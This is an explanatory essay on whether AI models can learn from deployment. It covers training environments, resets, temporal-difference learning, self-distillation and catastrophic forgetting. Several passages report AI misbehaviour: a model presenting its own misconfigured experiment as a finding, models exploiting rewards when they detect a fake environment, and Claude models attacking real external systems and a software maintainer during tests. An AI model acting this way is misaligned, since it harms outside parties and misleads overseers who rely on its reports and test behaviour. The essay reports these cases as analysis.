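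METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has produced evidence both for and against skills carrying over. Patel reports that METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-scoped tasks as a year earlier, mostly because it used AI in research. Anthropic reported that by August Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. This is real work, so at least some skills have carried over. But it is also unusually favourable to carry-over, since much of it is programming and many experiments produce a numerical result.

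METR then tested public models on less favourable tasks and presented the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at programming. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so the first result is evidence against the idea that all work in the field is as easy to check as mathematics.

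The most direct measurements of ordinary work come from Epoch AI, which gave models tasks its employees do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and judged the results as it would judge an employee's. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models in October, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. An organisation could hand over a task only if a model met all of them. Epoch would have sent the work on every task back for revision if a person had submitted it.

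The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as programming and data analysis, than on tasks that involved judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An automatic check would have confirmed that the code ran, but noticing that the result made no sense required understanding the experiment's purpose.

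The graphics task bears on whether a model can learn a job from its context. Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's style, and it still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer's was clean and simple. Defenders of fixed weights expect a model to pick up an employer's habits by reading examples, which did not happen here. One task is little evidence, but Hong and colleagues list picking up patterns from examples among the models' general weaknesses.

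Epoch has since tested newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of general capabilities. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models tested met the standard for employees. In an earlier round, however, Fable 5.1 made acceptable basic charts on the first try most of the time, so Epoch dropped that task from the evaluation and now partly automates it. A standard of 100% can hide a lot of progress until a model suddenly becomes useful.

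Records from inside AI companies show a similar gap. Researchers often describe a model by its time horizon, which is how long people need to do the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios deserve little weight because the benchmark figures are extrapolations and the companies' tasks are different in kind, but a gap that large is unlikely to come from the method alone.

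None of these measurements compares a model with and without its practice in environments, so they can't show how much the practice contributed. A model may fail at Epoch's graphics because its skills did not carry over, or because nobody taught it to judge a chart. The measurements do show that success on checkable tasks has become a poor guide to success elsewhere. Patel and Kapoor's group largely agree on this, but disagree about whether skill at checkable tasks is enough to automate the research that would improve models at other tasks.

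### What a simulation leaves out

Even in programming, where training environments work best, they differ from real work. Jackson and colleagues call this difference a train-test mismatch. Developers can simulate a computer much more faithfully than a robot's surroundings, but they can't simulate the person using the computer as faithfully.

A task in a training environment usually comes with complete instructions. A real user might ask for a "nicer" login page, reject the first version, and only then mention that the company's lawyers have to approve any change to the wording. Developers can have another model play the user, and Jackson and colleagues consider this research promising, but the imitation introduces errors. For example, an agent that practised with an unrealistically patient simulated user might learn to ask too many questions. Cursor trains Composer on real interactions partly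 to avoid simulating users.

Suppliers are trying to make training environments more like real work. Barber and Denain report growing interest in environments where an agent deals with a user over several turns. Coding environments are also expanding from a single repository to something like an engineer's actual workplace, with a task tracker and a code editor. The graders are harder to improve. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many different solutions will pass the unit tests, but some are better engineering than others.

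Federico Cassano of Cursor told Sequoia Capital that a training environment has to resemble a user's computer as closely as possible, because a model can sometimes tell when the environment is fake. It then behaves differently than it does in production, using tricks that raise its reward in that environment.

A model can behave differently in training and in deployment without any intention to deceive, because its behaviour depends on its situation, including any signs of an artificial setting. Suppose every training machine has the same unusual user name, and a shortcut satisfies the grader on those machines. Training will then make the model more likely to take the shortcut when it sees that name. A customer's computer has a different user name, so the model may never take the shortcut there, but it may also fail to match the good results that the shortcut produced in training. Tests in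 the training setting would also give a misleading picture of the released model.

A model can also treat a real setting as if it were artificial. Between late July and early September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged their behaviour misaligned, concluding that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal what they had done.

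A belief that the target is fake does not seem to fully explain why such a model attacks. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, Claude Mythos 5 acted against a real software project and its maintainer, although the institute says no harm resulted. The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. It reported in October that the attack rate did not fall. When the institute asked the model separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful.

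A mistake about the setting therefore can't be the whole cause, unless the model disregarded what the institute told it. The model could answer a question about harm correctly and still act against that answer during a task. These findings also don't establish that practice in artificial environments produced the behaviour. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of their restraint would carry over to a real job.

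## Why outcomes that happen only once are hard to learn from

Training on real jobs would save developers from having to make a simulation realistic, but they would lose one of a simulation's most useful features, the model's ability to go back to the start and try again.

### What a reset provides

When a developer resets the practice repository before each attempt, every attempt begins with the same files, instructions and tests. If one attempt passes and another fails, the model must have done something differently, unless the software behaves randomly. Comparing attempts during training can therefore show which actions lead to success.

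Resets also give a model more chances to find a rare success. A model with a 2% chance of fixing the bug on each attempt has about a 73% chance (1 − 0.98^64) of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts, and about a 92% chance in 128. After release, the same model gets one attempt per customer. It would fail for about 98 in 100 customers, and a failure alone doesn't show what would have worked.

Many training environments can also save their state partway through an attempt and return to it later. *Branching Policy Optimization* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this to assign credit more precisely. The method completes one attempt, finds the steps where the model was least certain what to do, returns to each and tries several other actions there. It then compares each action with the alternatives from the same point.

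To see why this helps, imagine that the model begins by forming a theory about the bug, which is right half the time. With the right theory, its fix passes 80% of the time. With the wrong one, it never passes. Overall, 40% of attempts pass, and the variance of the result is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If R is the result, s is the situation once the model has its theory, and V(s) is the chance of passing from there, the variance splits into two parts:

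Var(R) = average of Var(R given s) + Var(V(s))

0.24 = 0.08 + 0.16

Two-thirds of the variation comes from the theory an attempt starts with. When training compares whole attempts, this variation obscures the effect of everything the model does afterwards. Starting all the attempts from the same theory removes this variation.

A model with 7 billion weights solved 29.8% of a set of real GitHub issues when trained with branching, compared with 24.0% when trained with GRPO, which starts every attempt from the beginning. Saving the state took about 2 seconds, while an average attempt took 3 minutes. The gain doesn't seem to come from more attempts. In a simulated online shop, raising ordinary attempts per task from 8 to 13 increased success only from 62.1% to 62.4%, while branching reached 67.8%.

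The method assumes that a restored environment will behave just as the original would have. That is reasonable for a software container, but once a customer has read a bad email, nobody can return them to the state they were in before reading it.

### One result and several possible causes

A customer's build might break on a Friday, just after the model has applied a fix and a colleague has changed the server's settings by hand. In a training environment, a developer could run the build again with only one of the two changes. The customer is more likely to go back to Thursday's version and carry on working, and then the model can't tell which change caused the failure.

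Other results come late or not at all. A poor design may cause no trouble until someone tries to extend the program a year later, and a user who gives up on the model may simply close the window. By the time a result arrives, the customer may have replaced the software or hired new staff, so the lesson may no longer apply.

Krishnan and Evans (2025) encountered these problems in *RLNVR* when they tried to train a model to write social media posts. Each post has only one outcome. If few people respond, the post may be bad, the topic may be dull, the timing may be wrong, or the platform may have shown it to hardly anyone.

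GRPO can't learn from a single outcome, because in a group of one the average reward is the reward itself, so the advantage is always zero. A deployed model therefore needs some other baseline (an estimate of how well the attempt should have gone).

The simplest substitute baseline is an average over many users. Training still moves in the right direction on average, because the baseline doesn't depend on what the model did, but it doesn't account for how hard each task was. If half the tasks have a 95% chance of success and half have a 5% chance, the shared average is 50%. A success should have an advantage of 0.05 on an easy task and 0.95 on a hard one, but with the shared average it has 0.5 on both. The average squared advantage rises from 0.0475 to 0.25, so a developer would need roughly five times as many interactions for an equally steady update.

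Krishnan and Evans subtract a narrower average, which is the mean response to the same person's recent posts (typically the last five with links). This corrects only crudely for audience size, because a post that gets 20 more likes than usual scores +20 whether the account normally gets 100 likes or 5. To correct for topic, they first choose a news article and then collect different people's posts about it, which partly recreates the missing group.

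Their prototype avoids publishing thousands of test posts by rewarding the model for writing posts similar to past successes. The model therefore learns from the consequences of other people's posts, not its own. They left a full evaluation for later work, so the prototype is better evidence that the problem exists than that this approach solves it.

### Learning before the final result

Sutton proposes handling late results with a value function, a learned estimate of how well things will eventually turn out. Patel asked him how an AI could learn to build a startup when the only reward might be a sale after ten years. Sutton replied that a founder who makes progress becomes more confident of the final result, and that this increase in confidence rewards the steps that led to it. Likewise, a chess player who takes a piece can learn that the move was good before the game ends.

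The method, temporal-difference learning, is one that Sutton himself developed. Leaving out the usual discount for later rewards, it calculates an error after each step:

δ = r + V(new situation) − V(old situation)

Here r is any reward received during the step and V is the value function. If a startup has a 2% chance of selling for $1 billion and is otherwise worth nothing, V is $20 million. Signing a large customer might raise the chance to 5% and V to $50 million. The error is +$30 million, and training reinforces the decisions that won the customer, years before any sale. The errors over the ten years add up to the final payment minus the original estimate, so the method spreads credit for the result over the steps.

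It is hard to know that a large customer raises the chance from 2% to 5%. Sutton cites TD-Gammon, which used temporal-difference learning to play backgammon as well as the best humans, but it could play as many games against itself as it needed, while a founder has one company. The estimate would have to come from experience with other companies, and Sutton told Patel in the same interview that researchers have no good methods for making networks generalise well from one situation to another. If the value function overrated press coverage, it would reward the founder for seeking publicity, perhaps for years, before the company's failure corrected it.

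For language models, a value function can also do worse than a simple group average. In tests by He and colleagues, PPO, which relies on a value function, solved 19.4% of the GitHub issues, while GRPO, which uses a group average, solved 24.0%. PPO also did worse in the other two environments. But a group average requires repeated attempts at the same task, which those tests allowed, so a weak value function may still be the best option when a model gets only one attempt.

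Patel also doubted that an estimate of success could carry all the information a new employee picks up. Sutton wasn't sure, but said that an agent learns from everything it observes, not just from rewards. His design includes a model of what each action leads to, along with a policy, a value function and a way of representing the agent's current situation. An agent that loses a client would record the loss, but it could also learn that this client checks every invoice against the contract. Text from a session can provide a similarly detailed training signal.

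### Why developers combine many users

Until those methods work better, developers can reduce the noise by averaging results from many interactions. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so a hundred times as many interactions reduce it to a tenth. The colleague who changed the settings on Friday has little effect on the average of a large batch, because that change affected only one customer's result.

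Cursor's 2.28% rise in the share of Composer's edits that users kept gives a sense of the numbers. Jackson and colleagues don't report the original share, but if it was 50% and the increase is relative, the new share is 51.14%. A standard formula gives the number of interactions, n, that each version needs for a test to detect the difference:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

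Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The value 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The formula gives about 30,000 interactions for each version, or 60,000 in total. If the original share were 80%, it would give about 7,300 for each. The formula treats interactions as independent, so more would be needed if many came from the same users.

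This calculation applies to comparing two finished versions of an agent, not to choosing the size of a training batch. Training can make progress through many small updates, even if no test could detect the effect of any single one. But one customer's reaction is still weak evidence of whether an agent has improved. If each job took a week, 60,000 results would require 60,000 weeks of work.

An A/B test also provides part of what a reset does. Cursor can't give two versions the same user at the same moment, but it can assign users at random, so that other causes affect both versions about equally. This works for comparing two versions across thousands of users, but one customer can't use it to find out which of an agent's 300 actions broke the build.

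### Tasks that a model can replay

In the June 2026 essay, Patel argues that a task must therefore have a checkable result and also be "grindable", meaning that many copies of a model can attempt it in parallel in a simulator that behaves the same way each time. Patel's example is computer use, in which a model operates ordinary websites and applications. Checking whether an order went through or a tax return was submitted is easy, yet models had improved much more slowly at computer use than at coding. Patel's explanation is that if a thousand agents try the same Amazon checkout, the company will detect and block them.

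Patel acknowledges other causes. Models see much less good visual data than text during pretraining, and an hour of video takes up about a million tokens of context. But environment builders do avoid what they can't replay. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) describes an automated system that turns public code projects into training tasks. The system excludes projects that need external services, outbound network access, graphical interfaces or special hardware, and accepts networking projects only if their tests use local connections or simulate external calls.

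The same problem affects tests. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) contains 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. It uses rebuilt versions of 31 web services, including email and banking, because live sites change their layouts, block bots and can't return to an earlier state. In one task, the model files an expense claim and has to react when a new email changes what it should do. So a replayable environment can change during a task, provided that somebody has scripted the changes.

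In June, the best model on this test, Claude Opus 4.8, completed only 20.6% of the tasks, although it scored 83.5% on an older test with much shorter tasks. It could operate the software but lost track of instructions, missed information that arrived partway through, and guessed when it should have asked the user. Scores have since risen quickly. Steel.dev's leaderboard for the test lists results for Claude Fable 5.1 and for the model in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a November result on a newer version of the test.

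| Model | Version of the test | Partial credit | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OSWorld 2.0 | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OSWorld 2.0, offline subset | 72.6% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | OSWorld 2.0, modified tasks and grading | 77.9% | 41.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | OSWorld 2.1, offline set | 89.3% | – |

The versions differ, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, and partial credit makes the models look better than they are. A task has about 27 checkpoints on average, and a model that met each one 97% of the time, independently of the others, would complete only 44% of such tasks. Fable 5.1 still completed about twice the share of tasks that Opus 4.8 did, and progress in computer use no longer looks slow.

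This is compatible with Patel's argument, because Patel expected rapid progress once AI could build good copies of common applications, but the scores don't show whether such copies caused the progress. The scores also come from a test that its developers designed to be replayable, so they provide little evidence about tasks that can't be replayed.

Patel's examples of harder tasks are building a business, winning a court case, trading profitably and helping a candidate win an election. The results may take months or years, and nobody can rerun an election a thousand times, changing one speech each time, to find out which speech mattered.

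### Ways around the problem

AI can already build some of the copies. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), GPT-5.2 received screenshots of a real site and wrote a working copy, along with scripts to reset it. *Weblica* (2026) used Claude Code to generate new sites. These sites had no server, and the browser stored details such as the contents of the shopping cart. A model could learn to navigate a shop like this, but not what to do when a warehouse runs out of stock after taking the order. Both projects used models that are now well out of date, so newer models could build much better copies.

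People are harder to simulate. *OSWorld 2.0* gives its simulated user a fixed set of facts for answering questions, which is enough for an expense claim. A simulated court would need a judge who reacted to a new argument as the real judge would, and a better coding model doesn't provide that.

A model might instead build its own simulators, which Patel calls "dreaming" and describes as much more speculative. EfficientZero, a program that plays Atari games, learns from little real play because it simulates dozens of games for each step it takes in the real one. Patel thinks it would probably beat a human beginner if both had two hours to learn an unfamiliar game. A language model could similarly write environments based on one user's work, practise in them and update its weights.

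Simulated practice would help most when a model knows how a situation works but hasn't worked out what to do. A campaign adviser that practised on simulated voters would get better at persuading voters as it imagined them. If it was wrong about what real voters cared about, more practice would reinforce the wrong strategy, and only contact with real voters could correct the mistake.

The remaining option is to learn without resets. Patel notes that reinforcement learning in a changing world that can't be reset is a known open problem. Some robotics researchers have trained a second policy to return the robot to its starting position, so that it can practise unattended. An office agent could similarly restore a file it had edited, but it couldn't undo an email it had sent or a contract it had signed.

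Some of the hard cases contain smaller events that repeat. A campaign can send different leaflets to thousands of randomly chosen households, and a business can test two prices. These experiments give quick results without a simulator. But the campaign still has to judge whether a leaflet that gets more replies also wins more votes, which again requires a good value function.

People also learn from events that can't be repeated. Lyndon Johnson lost a Senate race in 1941 and won one in 1948. Patel's argument is therefore more about how inefficiently models learn during training than about elections. A model can often learn from a single mistake within a session, but making that lesson last by changing the weights is much harder.

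## How experience from one session can be written into the weights

The easiest way to make a lesson last is to leave it in the context. Defenders of fixed weights expect this to be enough, but it takes a lot of memory. As a language model reads, it stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache to reuse later. Patel compares this cache with the weights of Llama 3 70B, an older open model from Meta. The cache grows by 320 kilobytes per token. The weights take up 70 billion × 16 bits, and Meta trained them on 15 trillion tokens, or about 0.075 bits per training token. Per token, the cache is about 35 million times larger.

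At that rate, a context of a little over 400,000 tokens takes as much memory as the whole model and is useful to only one customer. But the ratio compares storage space rather than useful information, since the text of a token takes only a couple of bytes and the model can rebuild the cache by rereading the text. Developers have also made the cache smaller, for example by letting the model refer back to only some of the earlier tokens. Patel mentions this work and does not think the design of the network is the main obstacle.

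A model can also keep short notes instead of everything it has read. *Prosaic Continual Learning* gives the example of a model with a million-token context, half of it reserved for the current task. If the model does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of permanent notes about each, the notes fill the other half in 50 days. By then, the developer may have released a better model that can inherit the notes and compress them. If the model writes only 1,000 tokens a day, the space lasts 500 days. Longer documentation can stay on disk until the model needs it.

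Notes work well for facts about a company, such as which language it prefers for emails, but Patel doubts that they work for skills. Patel compares them to a saxophone class in which each student tries the instrument once, writes down what went wrong, and hands the notes to another student who has never played. Unlike that student, a language model already has many skills and may only need a note about which one to use. Experiments can show whether putting the same lessons into the weights works better.

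### A model as its own teacher

Suppose a model has spent a week working for the customer whose build broke, and its notes now include an instruction to ask before editing the server's settings. On-policy self-distillation uses the model as both teacher and student. The teacher reads the notes and a task, while the student reads only the task. The student writes an answer, and at each position in it, training compares the probabilities that the teacher and student assign to possible next tokens. The student's weights are then adjusted to bring the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. If this works, the student will ask before editing the settings even without the notes.

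The quantity that training reduces is:

L = average of [ (1 ÷ |y|) × Σₜ KL( student(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ teacher(· | e, x, y₍<t₎) ) ]

Here x is the task, e is the lessons, y is the student's answer, |y| is its length in tokens, and y₍<t₎ is the part of the answer before token t. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two sets of probabilities, p and q, is KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p ÷ q), summed over the possible next tokens. So L is the average divergence between the student's and teacher's next-token probabilities over answers the student wrote.

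For example, the student might give a 60% probability to a token that starts an edit and 40% to one that starts a question, while the teacher gives them 10% and 90%. The divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.1) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.9), or about 0.75. It falls to zero when the two sets of probabilities match. This version is called the reverse divergence because the student's probabilities weight the sum. It mainly penalises the student for often choosing tokens that the teacher would rarely choose.

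The method needs no outcome reward because the teacher's probabilities are the target. It also provides much more detailed feedback than GRPO, with 500 separate comparisons for a 500-token answer instead of a single advantage for the whole attempt. It needs only one attempt per task, so it is better suited to work that can't be repeated.

Someone still has to decide whether the lessons are right. If the notes are wrong, the teacher will be wrong too, and training will copy the mistake into the weights. One possible check is Patel's suggestion that the user approve a week's work before the model learns from it.

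Patel also raises the problem that once the student makes a mistake, the rest of its answer follows from that mistake, and the teacher can only give feedback on text it would never have produced. Patel thinks the teacher could rewrite the answer from the mistake onwards, but the student would then be learning partly from text it did not write, which loses some of the benefit of on-policy data.

### Online Experiential Learning

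In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026), Dong, Ye and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested the whole process, from playing to updating the weights, on two text games. They used open Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. In Frozen Lake, the model crosses a 3 × 3 grid with two holes. In Sokoban, it pushes a box onto a target in a 6 × 6 grid. They removed the rules from the instructions, so the model had to work them out from the game's replies, such as a message that it had hit a wall.

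Each round has two stages. In the first, extraction, the model plays some games, reads the records one at a time, and adds general lessons about the rules and good strategies to a list. The researchers repeated this ten times with different random seeds, which gave them ten lists.

The second stage, consolidation, uses records of other games, each cut off before one of the model's moves. The student writes the next move, and training compares it with a teacher that has one of the lists in its context. The teacher's weights stay fixed during the round. The student never has to finish the game, so the developer doesn't need access to the game during training. This would matter in deployment, because a developer usually can't run a customer's systems. After consolidation, the improved model plays new games and the cycle starts again.

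The first round produced these results on 128 maps that the researchers had kept out of training:

| Game and model | No lessons | Lessons in the context | Lessons in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | 7.3% | 23.8% | 31.1% |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 7.5% | 18.2% | 21.4% |

Pass rates rose again in later rounds. In Frozen Lake, the answers also shrank to about 70% of their original length by the third round.

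So the same lessons helped more when they were written into the weights than when they were placed in the context. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the student having practised applying the lessons to many positions that weren't used to write them. The gap may be smaller for larger models, since they found that the 1.7-billion-weight model made poor use of long contexts.

The extraction stage was essential. When the researchers used raw records of Sokoban games instead of lessons, the pass rate was 10.9% with the records in the context and only 7.8% after consolidation, hardly better than with no experience. The 1.7-billion-weight model also did better with its own lessons (31.1%) than with lessons from a model more than twice its size (22.7%). Passing notes from one model to another may therefore work less well than *Prosaic Continual Learning* assumes, although that paper describes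 a newer model inheriting an older one's notes.

Some of the lessons were wrong. In Sokoban, the symbol X marks the box that the player has to push, but a lesson printed in the paper calls it an obstacle. Another gives the aim as reaching the target, when the player has to push the box there. Other advice, such as checking that a move does not run into a wall, was sound, and the pass rate nearly tripled. But the method has no step that separates good lessons from bad ones, so it trains the model on both.

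To test for forgetting, the researchers measured how well the 1.7-billion-weight model followed ordinary written instructions over two rounds of Frozen Lake. Its score stayed close to the original. When they trained the student on the teacher's answers instead of its own, the score clearly fell.

The model learned from text games, although the paper presents its method as learning from deployment. Each game lasted at most five turns, the model saw the result of every move immediately, and it could always start another game. One round of consolidation used 1,280 games of Frozen Lake or 6,400 of Sokoban, whereas a customer will not have 6,400 broken builds for a model to learn from. The experiment shows that lessons can move from the context into the weights, but it does not show that a model can get good lessons from a week of office work.

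### Learning from what users write back

During deployment, much of the evidence about a model's mistakes comes from its users. Cursor turns their reactions into rewards, but a numerical reward preserves little of what a user wrote. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two answers, one correct but wordy and the other compact but full of typos. Both might score 0.8, although they need opposite changes. The paper instead trains a model to produce an answer from a task and the written feedback the answer received. After training, a user can ask for an answer that would earn praise. In the paper's first experiments, this method matched or outperformed GRPO.

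Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, instead use a user's next message as the lesson in self-distillation. If a user asks for a yes or no and gets a full sentence, they may complain. The researchers put the complaint into the model's context and calculate how probable each token of the original answer would have been if the model had known about it. The advantage of token i is:

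Aᵢ = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<i₎) ÷ π(yᵢ | x, y₍<i₎) ]

Here π is the model's probability, x is the conversation so far, y is the model's answer and o is the user's next message. If the user's complaint lowers a token's probability from 50% to 5%, the token's advantage is ln(0.1), or about −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. The word "yes" can keep its probability while the probability of the rest of the sentence falls. If the user changes the subject, the probabilities barely move and the model learns almost nothing.

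The researchers trained several small models on 14,000 logged conversations, which contained about 50,000 replies to the assistant. The conversations came from WildFeedback, a selection from the WildChat collection that favours conversations with signs of dissatisfaction or requests for corrections. They also tried 14,000 random conversations from WildChat. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
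|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general answers) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (mathematics and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small but consistent for the selected conversations. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 in mathematics and coding. Ordinary training on the logged answers cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so the improvement did not come from imitating those answers.

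Real people wrote the replies, but they were replying to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the Qwen models learned from the consequences of other models' actions. In a second set of experiments, the model learned from replies to its own answers, but Qwen3-8B simulated the users. One simulated user wanted short, casual summaries for beginners. After 50 exchanges, a judge preferred the trained Qwen3-4B to the original more than 85% of the time, and after 200 exchanges more than 95%. The trained model matched or beat a model that had a full description of the user's tastes in its context. When the simulated user's tastes reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. But Qwen3-8B was also the judge, and real people are less consistent than a simulated user.

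*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method for handling user replies that contain several requests at once. The model splits each reply into parts and sorts them. A factual correction should change how the model answers everyone. A kitchen analogy that a user asks for suits some answers but should not become a habit, and an unrelated request for a poem is not feedback on the earlier answer. The researchers train one small set of added weights, called an adapter, on the corrections, and a second adapter to learn when an optional preference applies. This might reduce the conflict that Javed complains about between users who share one model. The researchers tested the method on logged and simulated feedback, not on live users.

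The longest of these tests also used simulated users. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, gave small Qwen3 models 30 tasks a day and trained an adapter each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. The study ran 127 such "lives", some lasting a simulated year. It used ordinary fine-tuning instead of self-distillation, but any system that learns from users also has to decide which experiences are worth keeping.

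When the model judged its own work, it improved at first and then got worse. Kongsilp therefore trained a separate model to read users' reactions. One version classified polite thanks as success, and three of its five lives collapsed after the first night's training. A stricter version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five lives did nearly as well as a model that learned from the true results. But it accepted few lessons, and by day 60 it was no better than a model judging its own work.

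In a customer service test, the simulated customers couldn't see whether the model had completed their request. The judge read their reactions correctly, but in 80% of the attempts it accepted, the model had failed and the customer had thanked it anyway. No method of reading replies can recover information that the user never had. User reactions are a better source of lessons when the user can see the failure, as with a broken build.

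### Limiting what the model forgets

Even training on a correct lesson can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of older abilities. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates given answers. The researchers trained a 3-billion-weight model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and tested its older abilities on six unrelated benchmarks. These abilities hardly changed as the model improved at the new task with GRPO, but they declined with fine-tuning, most sharply after training on mathematics.

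The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's probabilities on the new task had moved from the original model's, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. This explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition network and 71% in language models.

A simple case shows why on-policy training changes a model less. Suppose a model chooses correct method A 40% of the time, correct method B 10% of the time, and a wrong method otherwise. Reinforcing its own successes can raise its accuracy to 100% by doubling both correct shares, to 80% and 20%, which gives a divergence from the original model of ln 2, or about 0.69. Fine-tuning on examples that all use method B can also raise its accuracy to 100%, but the divergence is ln(1 ÷ 0.1), or about 2.3.

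To check whether the distance mattered more than the algorithm, the researchers worked out which correct answers would move the small network least and fine-tuned it on those. The network forgot even less than it had with reinforcement learning.

Patel gives a different explanation, that reinforcement learning preserves old knowledge because it changes very few weights. *RL's Razor* found that this apparent sparsity came from a low-precision number format that rounded small changes away. With a more precise format, the changes were no longer sparse and performance was the same. The study tested only fairly small models, so it doesn't show whether the pattern holds for the largest ones.

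Self-distillation also trains a model on its own answers, so the model might be expected to forget little. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, found some support for this. They gave the teacher an expert's answer to each task and trained a 7-billion-weight model on science, tool use and medicine in turn. The model kept each skill as it learned the others, while one trained by ordinary fine-tuning lost earlier skills. The method took about four times as long as fine-tuning, and the researchers still saw some loss of older abilities.

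Self-distillation also depends on how well the model learns from its context. On science questions, it did worse than fine-tuning for a model with 3 billion weights, but 4 points better for one with 7 billion and 7 points better for one with 14 billion.

The same study trained a model on facts about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after its original training. Self-distillation produced fully correct answers 89% of the time, compared with 80% for fine-tuning. But a model with the right article in its context scored 91%. If the facts were already written down and the system could find the right article, there was little reason to change the weights.

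Researchers disagree about how self-distillation compares with GRPO. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) trained a model on programming and reported that self-distillation balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite when training models on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in sequence. Self-distillation raised the mathematics score from 32.7% to 56.4%, compared with 44.7% for GRPO. But by the end of the sequence, the self-distilled model's mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, and its tool-use score had dropped from 48.9% before any training to 9.9%. The GRPO model finished above its starting point in every category.

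Wang and colleagues point out that on-policy data determines only which answers the model trains on, while the teacher determines the direction of the change. In the example above, if the teacher has been given a solution that uses method B, it will favour B, and the student may shift far towards B even though A works just as well. Training on every token also makes the student copy the teacher's wording habits along with anything useful.

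Their results are more relevant to deployment than a test on one task would be, because a model that learned during deployment would go through many updates in a row. They also make it hard for developers to choose a method. Self-distillation forgot more than GRPO, but it can work without a checkable reward or repeated attempts at the same task, both of which GRPO needs and real work rarely provides.

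Updating the teacher less often is a partial remedy. When the teacher changed a little at every step, training was unstable and the mathematics score reached only 34.4%, even without any later tasks. Updating the teacher every ten steps and freezing it in between raised the score to 55.0%. Online Experiential Learning similarly replaces the teacher only between rounds. Another partial remedy is to average the weights from before and after training. Moving only halfway to the new weights raised the score on a difficult science test from 58.7% to 62.3%, close to the original 62.9%, but lost some of the gain in mathematics.

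Sutton thinks the learning algorithm has to change. He told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". Ordinary training changes weight wᵢ by −α × gᵢ, where gᵢ is the direction and strength of the correction and α is a step size shared by all the weights. As part of his cure, Sutton would give each weight its own step size, αᵢ, which the network learns from experience. If two weights each receive a correction of 2, but one has a step size of 0.01 and the other 0.0001, the first moves by 0.02 and the second by 0.0002. Most weights would have tiny step sizes, so learning from a new example would preserve most old knowledge.

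The other part is continual backpropagation, which Dohare, Sutton and colleagues introduced in *Nature* in 2024. Backpropagation is the standard way of calculating the corrections to a network's weights. A network starts with varied random weights, which give training many possible features to develop, but training reduces this variety over time. Continual backpropagation keeps adding new units with random weights, and ordinary training then tests whether they are useful. This mainly helps a network keep learning, while the separate step sizes protect what it has already learned.

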